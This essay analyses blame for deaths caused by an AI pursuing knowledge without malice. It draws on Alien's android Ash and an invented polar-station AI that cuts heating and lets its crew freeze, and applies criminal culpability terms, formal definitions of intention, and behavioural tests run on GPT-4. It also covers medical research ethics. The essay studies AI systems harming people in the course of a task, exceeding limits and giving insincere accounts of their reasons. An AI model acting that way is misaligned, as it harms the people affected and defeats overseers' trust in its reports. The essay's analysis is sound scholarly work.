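# When a machine without malice causes deaths in pursuit of knowledge: intent, indifference and blame

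## The question, a test case and the terms needed to judge it

A machine can cause deaths without wishing anyone harm. It may be pursuing a goal, such as answering a scientific question, and people may die because their deaths serve that goal or because the goal gives the machine no reason to prevent them. The film *Alien* (1979) contains a case of this kind. The *Nostromo*, a commercial towing ship with a crew of seven, is returning to Earth when a transmission from a strange planet draws it off course, and a lethal creature comes aboard. Late in the film, Ripley, one of the ship's officers, finds the company's Special Order 937. The British Film Institute essay *Alien at 40* quotes the order: "Priority one – insure return of organism for analysis. All other considerations secondary. Crew expendable."

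The ship's science officer, Ash, who turns out to be an android, carries out the order. He breaks quarantine to let an infected crew member back on board, and he attacks Ripley once she knows about the order, but little in the film suggests that he hates the crew. The ship's computer, Mother, works with him. Booker Horror's *ALIEN (1979, Director Ridley Scott)* calls Mother a sort of descendant of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In dialogue that IMDb reproduces, Ripley asks Ash what his order was. He answers that he was to bring back the life form, and adds, "All other priorities rescinded." Parker, one of the engineers, curses the company that gave the order, then Ash.

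Parker blames both the machine and the people who sent it, but it is not obvious that he is right to blame both. Can a machine deserve blame for deaths it has caused? Which of the people who built it, put it to work or gave it orders can deserve blame? Is there any difference that matters between not caring whether people die and meaning to kill them? The last question applies to people as much as to machines. According to BFI, the corporations in films of this kind operate with "total indifference" to the welfare of their employees, and presumably nobody at the company wanted the crew dead for its own sake either.

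*Alien* is a poor case to reason from, though. The company hoped to use the creature as a biological weapon or profit from it in some other way, so knowledge was never the only motive. We also can't tell from the film how likely the crew's deaths were when the company wrote the order, or what Ash would have done if he could have brought home both the creature and the crew.

### The polar station

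The following case is invented, with numbers chosen only to make comparison easy. An AI runs a polar research station with a crew of two, who either both live or both die. It can divert power from the heating, which gives the crew a 0.62 chance of dying, or wait for a supply ship, which gives them a 0.02 chance. The AI values only the answer to one question, so it scores an outcome 100 if it gets the answer and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not the crew survive. It takes the option with the higher expected value, which is 100 times the probability of getting the answer.

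In version 1 the AI studies fatal cold, and it gets its answer only if the crew die. Diverting the power is then worth 0.62 × 100 = 62, and waiting is worth 0.02 × 100 = 2, because there is a small chance that the crew die even if the heating stays on.

In version 2, the AI measures ice. It is certain to get the answer if it diverts the power and won't get it if it waits, so the comparison is 100 against 0. The AI knows that diverting the power will probably kill the crew, but this doesn't change the comparison because deaths don't affect its score.

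Version 3 is the same as version 2, with the same 100 against 0, except that the AI's model of the world does not contain the crew. The actual chance of death on the station is still 0.62, but the AI doesn't know anyone is there, so it has no estimate of that chance.

"Knows" and "values" are shorthand here for what the AI's model contains and how it scores outcomes. The case does not depend on whether a machine knows or values anything the way a person does.

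In every version the AI diverts the power, which raises the expected number of deaths from 0.04 to 1.24. No version involves malice, if malice means wanting harm to someone for its own sake and so being willing to give something up to bring it about. Even in version 1 the AI would give up nothing for a death that did not yield the answer. Versions 1 and 2 both show instrumental indifference, in which people's lives have no weight except as a help or a hindrance to the goal. The AI would still turn off the heating if the answer were worth 1 instead of 100, because nothing counts against doing so.

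Since the versions don't differ in the danger to the crew or in ill will, anyone who thinks they deserve different verdicts has to find another difference. One possible difference is the role the deaths play. In version 1 they are a means to the answer, and in version 2 they are a foreseen side effect. The doctrine of double effect rests on this contrast. Another possible difference is what the AI knew, which separates version 2 from version 3.

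### Causing a death, deserving blame for it and being liable

The word "responsible" can cause confusion because it may mean that someone had a duty, caused an outcome, or deserves blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates these senses, which resolves much of the confusion in a case like the polar station.

Causing is the least demanding of these terms. If the crew freeze because the AI diverted the power, then the AI caused their deaths in all three versions, whatever else is true of it. A storm can cause deaths in this sense too. To be blameworthy for something is to deserve blame for it, not merely to have caused it. In the encyclopedia's example, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If they had no reason to expect the explosion, they still caused it but may well not be to blame.

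The person at the switch has an excuse. A young child at the same switch would not need one, because a young child is not yet a moral agent, which is a being that can act for or against moral reasons and so can do wrong. Normal adults generally are moral agents, while most philosophers think very young children and non-human animals are not. If an AI is not a moral agent, no discovery about its aims could make it blameworthy, however bad those aims are. The discovery might still count heavily against the people who gave it those aims, or who knew about them and left it in charge of the heating.

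A moral agent that acts without malice may still be blameworthy. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that blame responds to the quality of a person's will toward others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he named indifference, along with contempt and malevolence, among the attitudes that people resent. This makes indifference a ground for blame but leaves open whether it is as bad as malevolence.

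Someone is liable if the law can punish them or make them pay. Liability and blame often go together, but either can exist without the other. Someone who betrays a friend's confidence may deserve blame but face no legal consequence, while some laws impose liability regardless of anyone's state of mind. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011), a study by legal scholars and scientists, gives some old examples. English law often held owners liable for damage their property did, however careful they had been. Under a doctrine called deodand, the early English and the ancient Norse blamed the property itself and destroyed it.

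The closest ancient parallel to a dangerous machine is probably the goring ox. The laws of King Alfred, borrowing almost word for word from the Book of Exodus, required people to stone an ox that had gored someone to death. An owner who knew that the ox habitually gored, and who failed to shut it in, was to die as well. Otherwise the owner was not liable. People could therefore kill the ox without deciding whether it had done wrong, and judge only the owner's guilt. That may be a sensible way to treat an AI too, but it has to be argued for rather than assumed.

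Modern criminal law already allows defendants that are not human beings. The *Model Penal Code*, as reproduced by UMKC School of Law, defines a "person" as any natural person and, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association. Under that definition, a prosecutor could charge the company in *Alien* but not Ash. In real cases, the people and companies behind a machine have three roles: the developer builds the system, the operator puts it to work and supervises it, and the user gives it a task. One party may have more than one role.

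### Four states of mind

Most crimes require both a wrongful act and a guilty mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. This requirement is awkward for AI because, as a lawyers' guide on Mondaq points out, a system acting on its own may leave real victims and no obvious person to punish. Deciding whether anyone had a guilty mind requires knowing what kinds there are.

The most useful list of terms comes from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute completed in 1962. It names four kinds of culpability, from most to least serious: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. They were meant in part to replace words like "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*). The Code is a model for legislatures and not itself law, but *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five US states whose culpability provisions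 draw on it. New Hampshire's statute uses the same four terms for every crime from murder down to misdemeanors (New Hampshire General Court, *General Requirements of Culpability*).

A person acts purposely with respect to a death when causing it is that person's "conscious object". In *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about which crimes count as violent felonies, Justice Elena Kagan's opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) gives the example of a driver who hates a neighbor and steers straight at him, wanting to hit him.

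A person acts knowingly when he is aware that the death is practically certain to follow, "whatever his affirmative desire", in Kagan's words (quoted in the American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, 2021). Kagan's example is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in the road and drives on, knowing that the car will hit him. The driver has nothing against the pedestrian and would prefer a clear road. Kagan nevertheless treated him, like a driver who hits someone on purpose, as having used force against another person.

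Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where taking the risk is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in *Borden*, gave the example of a driver who speeds through a neighborhood and hits a child. In the passage Courthouse News quotes, the driver did not know "to a practical certainty" that this would happen, but knew of the risk and ignored it. A person is negligent if they are unaware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk they should have noticed, and their failure to notice it is a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. A driver who backs quickly out of a driveway beside a school without looking behind, and never thinks of the children walking past, could be negligent.

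The getaway driver is relevant to machines because he shows that a person can bear the victim no ill will and still fall into the second most serious category, knowing. The line between knowing and reckless is less secure than the definitions suggest. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a hunter who shoots at a bird over a person's head and kills the person by mistake is reckless, while a hunter who shoots through the person to hit the bird acts knowingly. The law long managed without this distinction. Shen and colleagues describe it as an American invention and found no clear statement of it before the 1830s.

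They also used 150 short scenarios to test whether ordinary people can apply the four categories. ABA Journal's *Jurors Confuse Knowing and Reckless Conduct, Study Finds* describes some in which a man named John drops wooden planks on a bike trail. In one he wants to injure noisy cyclists, and in another a sudden wind tears the planks from his hands. Participants were good at recognizing purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct. Even with the definitions, they could not reliably tell knowing from reckless conduct, and in many instances they punished the reckless actor more severely. This is a reason to be cautious about any verdict on an AI that depends on whether a death was practically certain or only likely.

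Suppose a human engineer made the AI's choice at the polar station. In version 1 the engineer needs the crew to die, which looks like purpose even though the chance is only 0.62, because the definition of purpose sets no minimum probability. Version 2 is recklessness if the risk was unjustifiable. It isn't knowledge, because 0.62 is far below practical certainty. In version 3 the engineer is negligent at most, and only if a reasonable person would have realized there were people in the building.

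These labels may not apply to the AI, because they were defined for human minds. The definitions of purpose, knowledge and recklessness all use the word "conscious" or "aware", and negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed.

A person judging such a case has to begin with what the machine was trying to do, because the three versions look the same from outside. In each, the heating fails and two people freeze to death. The word "unjustifiable" then raises the question of whether a gain in knowledge could ever be worth a death. If it could not, the person next has to settle whether it matters if the deaths were a means or a side effect, and how indifference to life compares with an intent to kill. They need those answers before deciding whether the machine itself can deserve blame, a decision worth checking against how people actually judge machines and humans for the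 same death. The remaining questions are how much blame the developer, the operator and the user each deserve, and what the law does with a death that no person intended.

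## Finding out what the machine was trying to do

To tell the three versions of the polar station apart, an investigator has to work out what the AI was trying to achieve by diverting the power, and whether the crew's deaths helped it do so. Philosophers have long studied how to do this for people, and computer scientists have more recently turned some of their ideas into definitions that apply to machines.

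The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes between intending to do something in the future, doing something intentionally, and the intention with which someone acts, as when a person types in order to finish an article. The third sense matters here because nobody doubts that the AI diverted the power, but its purpose in doing so is still an open question.

### Asking why

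In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer "gives a reason for acting" (quoted in Stout, *Acting for a reason*). A person who knocks a cup off a table and explains that a noise startled them has answered a "Why?" question but hasn't given a reason for acting. The question also fails to apply if the person replies that they did not know they were doing it. One action has many descriptions, and a person may know they are doing it under some descriptions but not others.

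Asking "Why?" repeatedly produces a chain of answers. In version 1 of the station, where the AI studies fatal cold, it diverts the power to chill the rooms, chills them to kill the crew, and kills the crew to get its answer. In version 2, it diverts the power to run its instruments and runs them to measure the ice, and none of the answers mentions the crew. If someone asked the AI in version 3 why it was killing the crew, the true answer would be that it did not know it was. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe, notes that this chain reverses the order in which an agent reasons from an end to the means. A record of the AI's planning, if one survives, should therefore contain the same links.

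One of Anscombe's examples is close to version 2. A man is pumping water into a house. He knows the water will poison the people inside, but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping". His reply gives no reason for poisoning them, so Anscombe did not count it as an answer to "Why?" in her sense. She then asked whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so.

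The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar man, who takes money to pump the water and carries on after learning about the poison. It concludes that he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intended nor desired the harm. Ordinary speakers seem to make the same distinction. *Contrastive Intentions*, by Peet, cites work by Knobe in which people readily called a foreseen effect intentional, while most of them avoided saying that the person had intended it. A newspaper could therefore report that the AI in version 2 "intentionally" killed the crew, in the normal sense of the word, even if the AI did not intend their deaths. The distinction matters when reading reports of real cases.

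The philosopher Michael Bratman looked for signs of intention that don't depend on what anyone says about it. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces his best-known pair of cases. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and terrorize the enemy population. After much worry, Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both want to weaken the enemy and expect children to die, but only Terror Bomber's plan depends on the deaths.

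What a planner does next can show whether the plan requires a death. Peet draws three marks of intention from Bratman's work and applies them to Ben, whom a billionaire pays to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben discovers a family inside and reluctantly keeps pumping. If he intended to kill them, he would have to work out how to make sure they died. Choosing an option that let them live would be inconsistent with that intention, and he would normally make some effort to bring about their deaths. None of this is true of Ben, who would happily let the family escape if he could go on pumping.

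These marks would be useful at the station. Suppose the crew light a stove. In version 1 the stove threatens the AI's answer, so the AI has a reason to put it out if it can. In version 2 the stove doesn't affect the answer, so the AI has no reason to touch it. A log entry showing that the AI had locked up the spare fuel would be strong evidence for version 1, unless the AI needed the fuel for something else.

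Not everyone accepts the usual verdict on Ben. If he has honestly faced the fact that pumping will kill the family, his decision seems to include killing them, and many philosophers think that deciding to do something involves intending it. Peet's solution is that intentions are relative to alternatives. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he does not intend to kill them rather than let them live. This seems a fair description of version 2 as well, and the formal definitions below also compare what an agent did with something else it could have done.

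Applying this to a machine does not require a theory of machine consciousness. Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, calls a computer an "intentional system" if people can predict and explain its behavior by attributing to it beliefs, desires and the rationality to act on them. People could do this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996.

### Two formal definitions

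In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would not have chosen that action had the action made no difference to the outcome. To work out what the agent would have chosen, they use a model of what causes what, the probabilities the agent assigns, and a score (its "utility") for each way things could turn out, and they assume the agent picks the action with the highest expected score. They define degree of blameworthiness separately, without using intention.

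The simple definition of intent fails when an agent has more than one sufficient reason to act. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it to kill Sibella if Rufus were going to die anyway, and to kill Rufus if Sibella were. The simple definition therefore implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that would leave Louis with no reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway. That set contains both deaths. If he had wanted only Rufus dead, it would contain only Rufus's death.

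A definition of intent also has to identify which result the agent was hoping for. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die, even if the patient does die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the intended result is the one the agent ranks highest among those it considers possible. This gives the right verdict on the surgeon but causes problems in other cases.

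Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this work in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. By their definition, an agent intended an outcome if a different action would have been just as good, had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

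Ward and colleagues represent a case like this as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from the agent's decision to whatever it affects and from there to the agent's score. A diagram used to judge intent has to show the world as the agent believes it to be. In Bob's diagram, one path runs from the fire to the insurance money to his score. Another arrow runs from the fire to Alice's car and stops there. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its score. Such a path doesn't prove intention, which also depends on the numbers.

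The numbers enter through an inequality. Write *a* for what the agent did, *b* for an alternative, *Y* for a set of outcomes, and *W* for the circumstances in which those outcomes are held fixed. The condition, slightly simplified, is:

expected score of *a* ≤ expected score of *b*, with *Y* held in *W* at the values it would take under *a*

The left side is what the agent expected from its actual choice, *a*. The right side is what it could have expected from the alternative, *b*, if the outcomes in *Y* had happened anyway. If the right side is at least as large, those outcomes account for the whole advantage of *a* over *b*, which makes them the agent's reason for choosing *a*.

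On its own, the inequality could count unintended outcomes as intended. If Bob were guaranteed both the insurance money and the destruction of the car, he would again have no reason to start the fire. It doesn't follow that he intended to destroy the car, because guaranteeing the money alone would have been enough. Ward and colleagues therefore require the sets to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances satisfies the inequality.

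Ward and colleagues repair Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition by specifying the circumstances. Consider an app that recommends videos and scores points when its user watches them. It can keep the user watching by showing addictive videos. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns an especially high score, but the app can't make the user fall asleep. Because a sleeping user is the best possible result for the app, the earlier definition counts it as intending the user to watch when the user is asleep, but not when it deliberately picks an addictive video. This is the wrong way round. Ward and colleagues drop the requirement that the result be the best possible one. They prove that, under their definition, an agent intends an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome according to its own model of the world.

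The same flaw could produce a wrong verdict at the polar station. Suppose that in version 1 a rare illness might also kill the crew, whatever the AI does, and that deaths from the illness would give the AI a better answer, worth 150. The earlier definition would then imply that the AI intended the crew to die of the illness, which it can't influence, and did not intend them to die of the cold it had created.

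### The polar station, worked through

In version 1, diverting the power is worth 62 and waiting is worth 2. Suppose the AI waits, but the crew die in exactly the cases in which they would have died without heating. They then die with probability 0.62, each such case gives the AI its answer, and waiting is worth 0.62 × 100 = 62. This equals the value of diverting, so the inequality holds. Waiting is worth only 2 if nothing is held fixed, so no smaller set satisfies the inequality, and the AI therefore intended the deaths.

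The definition can identify more precisely which deaths the AI intended. Suppose that anyone who would die with the heating on would also die with it off. Then in 2 cases out of 100 the crew die whatever the AI does, and in another 60 they die only because it diverted the power. Holding the deaths fixed in just those 60 cases raises the value of waiting from 2 to 62. The AI therefore intended the deaths in those 60 cases, but not in the 2 where its choice made no difference.

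In version 2, diverting is worth 100 and waiting is worth 0. Waiting would still be worth 0 if the crew died anyway, because the AI would have no measurements of the ice, so the inequality fails. It would hold if the AI were guaranteed both the deaths and the answer, but the answer alone would be enough, so the deaths are excluded for the same reason as Alice's car. The diagram shows the same result without arithmetic, since no arrow leads from the deaths to the AI's score.

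In version 3 the test can't be applied, because the AI's model has no variable for the crew and so there is nothing to hold fixed. Ward and colleagues discuss a human case involving a narrower kind of ignorance. A man driving to his uncle's house to kill him loses control of the car out of nervousness and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and he killed him, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian.

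| | Diverting | Waiting | Waiting, with the deaths guaranteed | Did the AI intend the deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: studies fatal cold | 62 | 2 | 62 | Yes |
| Version 2: measures ice, knows the risk | 100 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Version 3: measures ice, has no model of the crew | 100 | 0 | Can't be calculated | No |

The probability of death has little effect on these verdicts. If diverting the power raised the chance of death only from 0.02 to 0.03, the AI in version 1 would still divert it, and would still intend the deaths. The Model Penal Code treats purpose the same way. Some legal definitions also include "indirect" intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain, as when someone bombs a plane to collect insurance on it. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave this out. Including it would not change the verdict on version 2, because the chance of death there is only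 0.62.

A finding that the AI in version 2 did not intend the deaths doesn't show that it took any care to avoid them. The inequality doesn't measure how much of its goal the AI would have given up to keep the crew alive.

The verdict on version 1 is less secure than it looks in the table, because it depends on which variables the investigator puts in the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one person and stop. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, whoever diverts the trolley intends to hit the person but not to kill them, whereas if a single variable covers both, they intend the death. A lawyer defending the station's AI could likewise say that it only intended the crew's body temperature to fall below a certain point. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner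 think a single variable is appropriate if the agent can't imagine one event without the other. That rule seems reasonable, and it supports the verdict here, since in version 1 the AI gets its answer only if the crew die. In a real case, though, investigators would need evidence of how the machine itself represented the harm, not just their own description of it.

### Testing what the machine does

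The calculation so far requires knowing the AI's beliefs and how it scores outcomes, which investigators usually can't observe directly in a modern AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of their definition that uses only behavior. The investigator guarantees an outcome in the system's environment and checks whether the system then acts differently. If it does, that is evidence that the outcome was at least part of its reason for acting.

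At the station, this test would have to be run in a simulation. In version 1, once the deaths are guaranteed, diverting and waiting are both worth 62, so the AI has no reason to prefer either. It might still divert the power, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that it had not intended the deaths. Subtracting one point for diverting would fix this. The AI would then wait in version 1, where diverting is worth 61 and waiting 62, but still divert in version 2, where diverting is worth 99 and waiting 0. The test would not distinguish version 2 from version 3, which would take other evidence about whether the AI's model included the crew.

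Ward and colleagues applied the idea to an agent that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level to collect a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training. When it was directly in front of the agent instead, the agent ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own for the agent's behavior, because they did not check every possible combination of outcomes. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

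On the original levels the two agents would have looked much the same. An investigator who relied on what the developers intended would have been right about only one of them. This is a good reason not to treat a developer's description of a system's goal as proof of what the system was pursuing when someone died.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and that is now far less capable than newer models. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it advised them to take the aspirin unless they were allergic. Its advice changed once help was guaranteed, which suggests it gave its first reply to get the user to seek help.

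In another example, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but carried on if the user mentioned an apple. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first, then towards "banana" once the user had said it. Getting the user to say "monkey" was an intended means, like the deaths in version 1. These examples show how to run the test and read the results. They are individual conversations, so we can't judge the test's reliability from them, and they are not evidence about the models of 2026.

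A rival method measures how effectively a system's behavior brought about the harm. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, calculate two numbers. The "scope of agency" is the gap between the highest and lowest probability of harm that the agent could have produced. The "intention-quotient" is how far up that range its actual behavior fell, from 0 to 1. They examined a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road with a parked truck blocking the view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, so they drew no conclusion. They then varied the road, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution to create scenarios where the car had more control. Across 21 scenarios, the quotient was 0.86 and the scope of agency 0.52, above their thresholds of 0.75 and 0.5 for evidence of intention.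 A differently programmed car had a quotient of 0.14, which counted as evidence against intention, and another stayed in between at 0.53 even after 100 scenarios.

The practical advantages of this approach are that it produces a graded result and allows for the answer that there isn't enough evidence. *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis by Cano Córdoba (2025), presents it as a way to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. But it would not distinguish between the three versions of the polar station case. The AI could produce a probability of death anywhere from 0.02 to 0.62, so its scope of agency is 0.60. It chose the option at the top of that range, so its intention-quotient is 1. Both numbers are the same in every version, including the one in which the AI doesn't know that anyone is there.

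Further scenarios would help only if, in some of them, the machine could get the answer without killing the crew or kill the crew without getting the answer. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only "incomplete evidence" of intentional behavior, partly because their method can't determine what the agent believes. Their numbers seem most useful for deciding whether a case deserves a closer look. The test from Ward and colleagues is better for deciding whether a death was a means or a side effect, if its assumptions hold.

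### How the test can go wrong

The most important assumption is that the system is good at pursuing its goals. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioral test agrees with their belief-based definition if the system would choose the best available policy after every change the investigator could make, and would depart from the alternative only for a strictly higher score. They argue that GPT-4 came close enough to this for the test to be useful, but say it is unclear how far language models fit the assumption. A system that fails to register that an outcome is now guaranteed may carry on as before, and so seem not to have intended that outcome when it did. A system that changes its behavior erratically may seem to have intended many outcomes that it did not.

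Investigators can at least check whether a system behaves as if it has any goal. Following Dennett's idea, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better one can predict a system's behavior by supposing that it pursues a given goal, though not necessarily well, than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. One that goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mistake one time in five therefore removes almost three-quarters of the evidence that the mouse is after the cheese. If a system scored near 0 on every goal investigators could think of, they would have little reason to trust a finding about what it intended.

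The test can also mislead because guaranteeing an outcome may give the system new information. Ward and colleagues report such a case themselves. GPT-4 translated a French text containing dangerous instructions when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to do what the text described. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to give the user dangerous knowledge, since it refused once the user already had it. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings, and the test does not settle which is right. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the text was about until the user mentioned it, in which case it did not intend to pass on the knowledge. Or it may have understood all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned the content explicitly, in which case it may have intended to pass the knowledge on.

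An investigator at the station could easily make the same mistake. Telling the AI in version 3 that the crew are going to die anyway also tells it that there is a crew. If a real system then stopped diverting the power, it might have done so because it had just learned about the people in the building, rather than because it had wanted them dead. It would be safer to change the simulated world without announcing the change, or to mention the crew in every run and vary only what happens to them.

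A machine's stated reasons are worth collecting, but mainly because they suggest which outcomes to test. In the "monkey" example, GPT-4 produced text labeled as internal reasoning, which set out the plan correctly. But the prompt had asked for that text, so it is part of the system's output and not a direct view of what produced its behavior. The more convincing evidence is that GPT-4 changed its hints after the user said "monkey". Anscombe's doubt about whether the man at the pump can settle his intentions by describing them applies at least as strongly to machines. Dennett makes a related point about HAL, the fictional computer in *2001*, which professes enthusiasm for its mission while the astronaut Dave is disconnecting it. Any being that can mean what it says can also be insincere.

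People can also attribute reasons to a machine after the event, and they may have done so after one of the first deaths blamed on a robot. Dennett describes a newspaper clipping from December 1981 about a repairman at the Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. A malfunctioning robotic arm pushed him against a gear-milling machine, which crushed him. He had not followed the instructions for shutting down the arm before entering its workspace. Dennett calls the story an anticlimax, since machines kill workers every day. He thinks it reached a Philadelphia newspaper because the public imagined that a robot might have a mind and evil intentions.

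MIT Technology Review's *When an AI finally kills someone, who will be responsible?* gives a much more dramatic account, quoting John Kingston of the University of Brighton on a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory. According to Kingston, the robot "erroneously identified the employee as a threat to its mission", calculated that the most efficient way to remove the threat was to push him into the machine next to it, killed him, and went back to work. The article doesn't name Kawasaki or give a year, but it is probably about the same death, because the country, the robotic arm and the way the worker died all match, and Kawasaki makes motorcycles.

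If so, the retelling has changed the account of what the machine was trying to do. Dennett describes a fault and a missed safety step, and nothing in his account suggests that the arm had any model of the repairman. In Kingston's account, the death is a means to the robot's goal, as in version 1 of the polar station. To support that account, an investigator would need evidence that the robot represented the worker, predicted what removing him would achieve, and would have left him alone if he had posed no threat. The article gives no such evidence and doesn't explain how anyone could have known what the robot had calculated.

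## Whether a gain in knowledge can justify a death

Even after an investigator has shown that the AI at the polar station diverted the power to get an answer, someone has to judge whether the answer was worth the danger to the crew. The label of recklessness in version 2 depends on this judgment, because taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable. Medical researchers have long faced the same problem, and they adopted many of their rules after learning that doctors had killed people, or let them die, to find something out.

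### The rules for research on people

In August 1947, American judges at Nuremberg ruled on the case of Karl Brandt, one of Hitler's physicians, and other Nazi doctors and officials. In some of the experiments at issue, doctors at the Dachau concentration camp immersed prisoners in ice water, and many died. The experiments were crimes even though the doctors wanted to learn how to save German airmen who had come down in cold seas.

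The judgment included ten conditions for experiments on people, which became the Nuremberg Code. The first, in LSU Law Center's *The Nuremberg Code*, is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The subject must be free from force and deceit, and must know the experiment's purpose and hazards. Under the sixth condition, the risk must not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. On its own, this would allow a very dangerous experiment if the problem were important enough. But the fifth condition rules out any experiment, however important, where there is, in the wording of Wayne State University's *The Nuremberg Code*, "an a priori reason to believe that death or disabling injury will occur". The judges allowed one exception, qualified with "perhaps", for experiments in which the doctors are subjects too. The tenth condition requires the scientist in charge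 to be ready to stop at any stage if continuing is likely to kill the subject.

Version 1 of the polar station breaks all of these conditions. Asking the crew first would fix only the lack of consent. A 0.62 chance of death seems reason enough to expect one, although the Code gives no number. The AI can't use the exception because it can't share the crew's risk of freezing to death. Version 2 is harder to classify. The AI is studying ice, so the crew aren't its subjects and the Code, read strictly, doesn't apply. But it would be strange if they had less protection because the AI had no interest in studying them.

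The Code did not stop American doctors from running dangerous experiments without consent. In "Ethics and Clinical Research" (1966), Henry Beecher, an anesthesiologist at Harvard, described 22 studies he considered unethical. In one, doctors treating 408 charity patients for typhoid withheld chloramphenicol, an antibiotic they already knew was effective, from 157 of them. Thirty-six of those 157 died (23%), compared with 20 of the 251 who got the drug (8%). By Beecher's reckoning, the drug would have saved 23 of the dead. He attributed most of the cases in his paper to thoughtlessness and carelessness rather than callousness. He also held that an experiment is ethical or unethical when it begins, and that a valuable result can't make it ethical afterwards.

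The best-known American case was still going on when Beecher wrote. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to study untreated syphilis in Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. CDC's *The Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* lists 600 men, 399 with syphilis and 201 without. Researchers told them they were being treated for "bad blood" and did not get their informed consent. The researchers originally planned to study the men for six to eight months, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *The Tuskegee Syphilis Study (1932–1972)*, but extended the study indefinitely to learn more about how the disease progressed. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice, but they did not offer it to the men. They published 13 reports between 1936 and 1973, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, and continued the study even though their own statistics showed that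 untreated syphilis was shortening the men's lives.

By 1972, when a press report led the government to end the study, 28 men had died of syphilis and 100 of complications, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Forty of the men's wives had caught the disease, and 19 children were born with it. This could have happened without anyone involved wanting these people dead, though it is hard to believe that the researchers would have treated white patients the same way.

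An official panel called the study "ethically unjustified" because, in the words the CDC quotes, the results were "disproportionately meager" compared with the known risks. This is a surprisingly weak reason, because it suggests that the study might have been acceptable if the researchers had discovered more. Beecher's principle and the Nuremberg requirement of consent both rule that out.

Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, which dates from 1964, producing knowledge is a legitimate purpose of research but can never take "precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants". The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024) shows that the drafters of the latest revision deliberately kept this wording. They considered adding "social value" to the purposes of research but dropped the idea, partly because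 members of the public found the phrase vague. The revised Declaration's ethical principles still apply during public health emergencies, when new knowledge may be urgently needed.

So a human researcher who ran the polar station as the AI does could not defend it by citing the value of the answer. This doesn't settle the moral question. A profession might adopt strict rules simply because researchers are bad judges of the value of their own work, and such rules could give the wrong result in a rare case where the benefit was real and enormous.

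### Jonas on progress and volunteers

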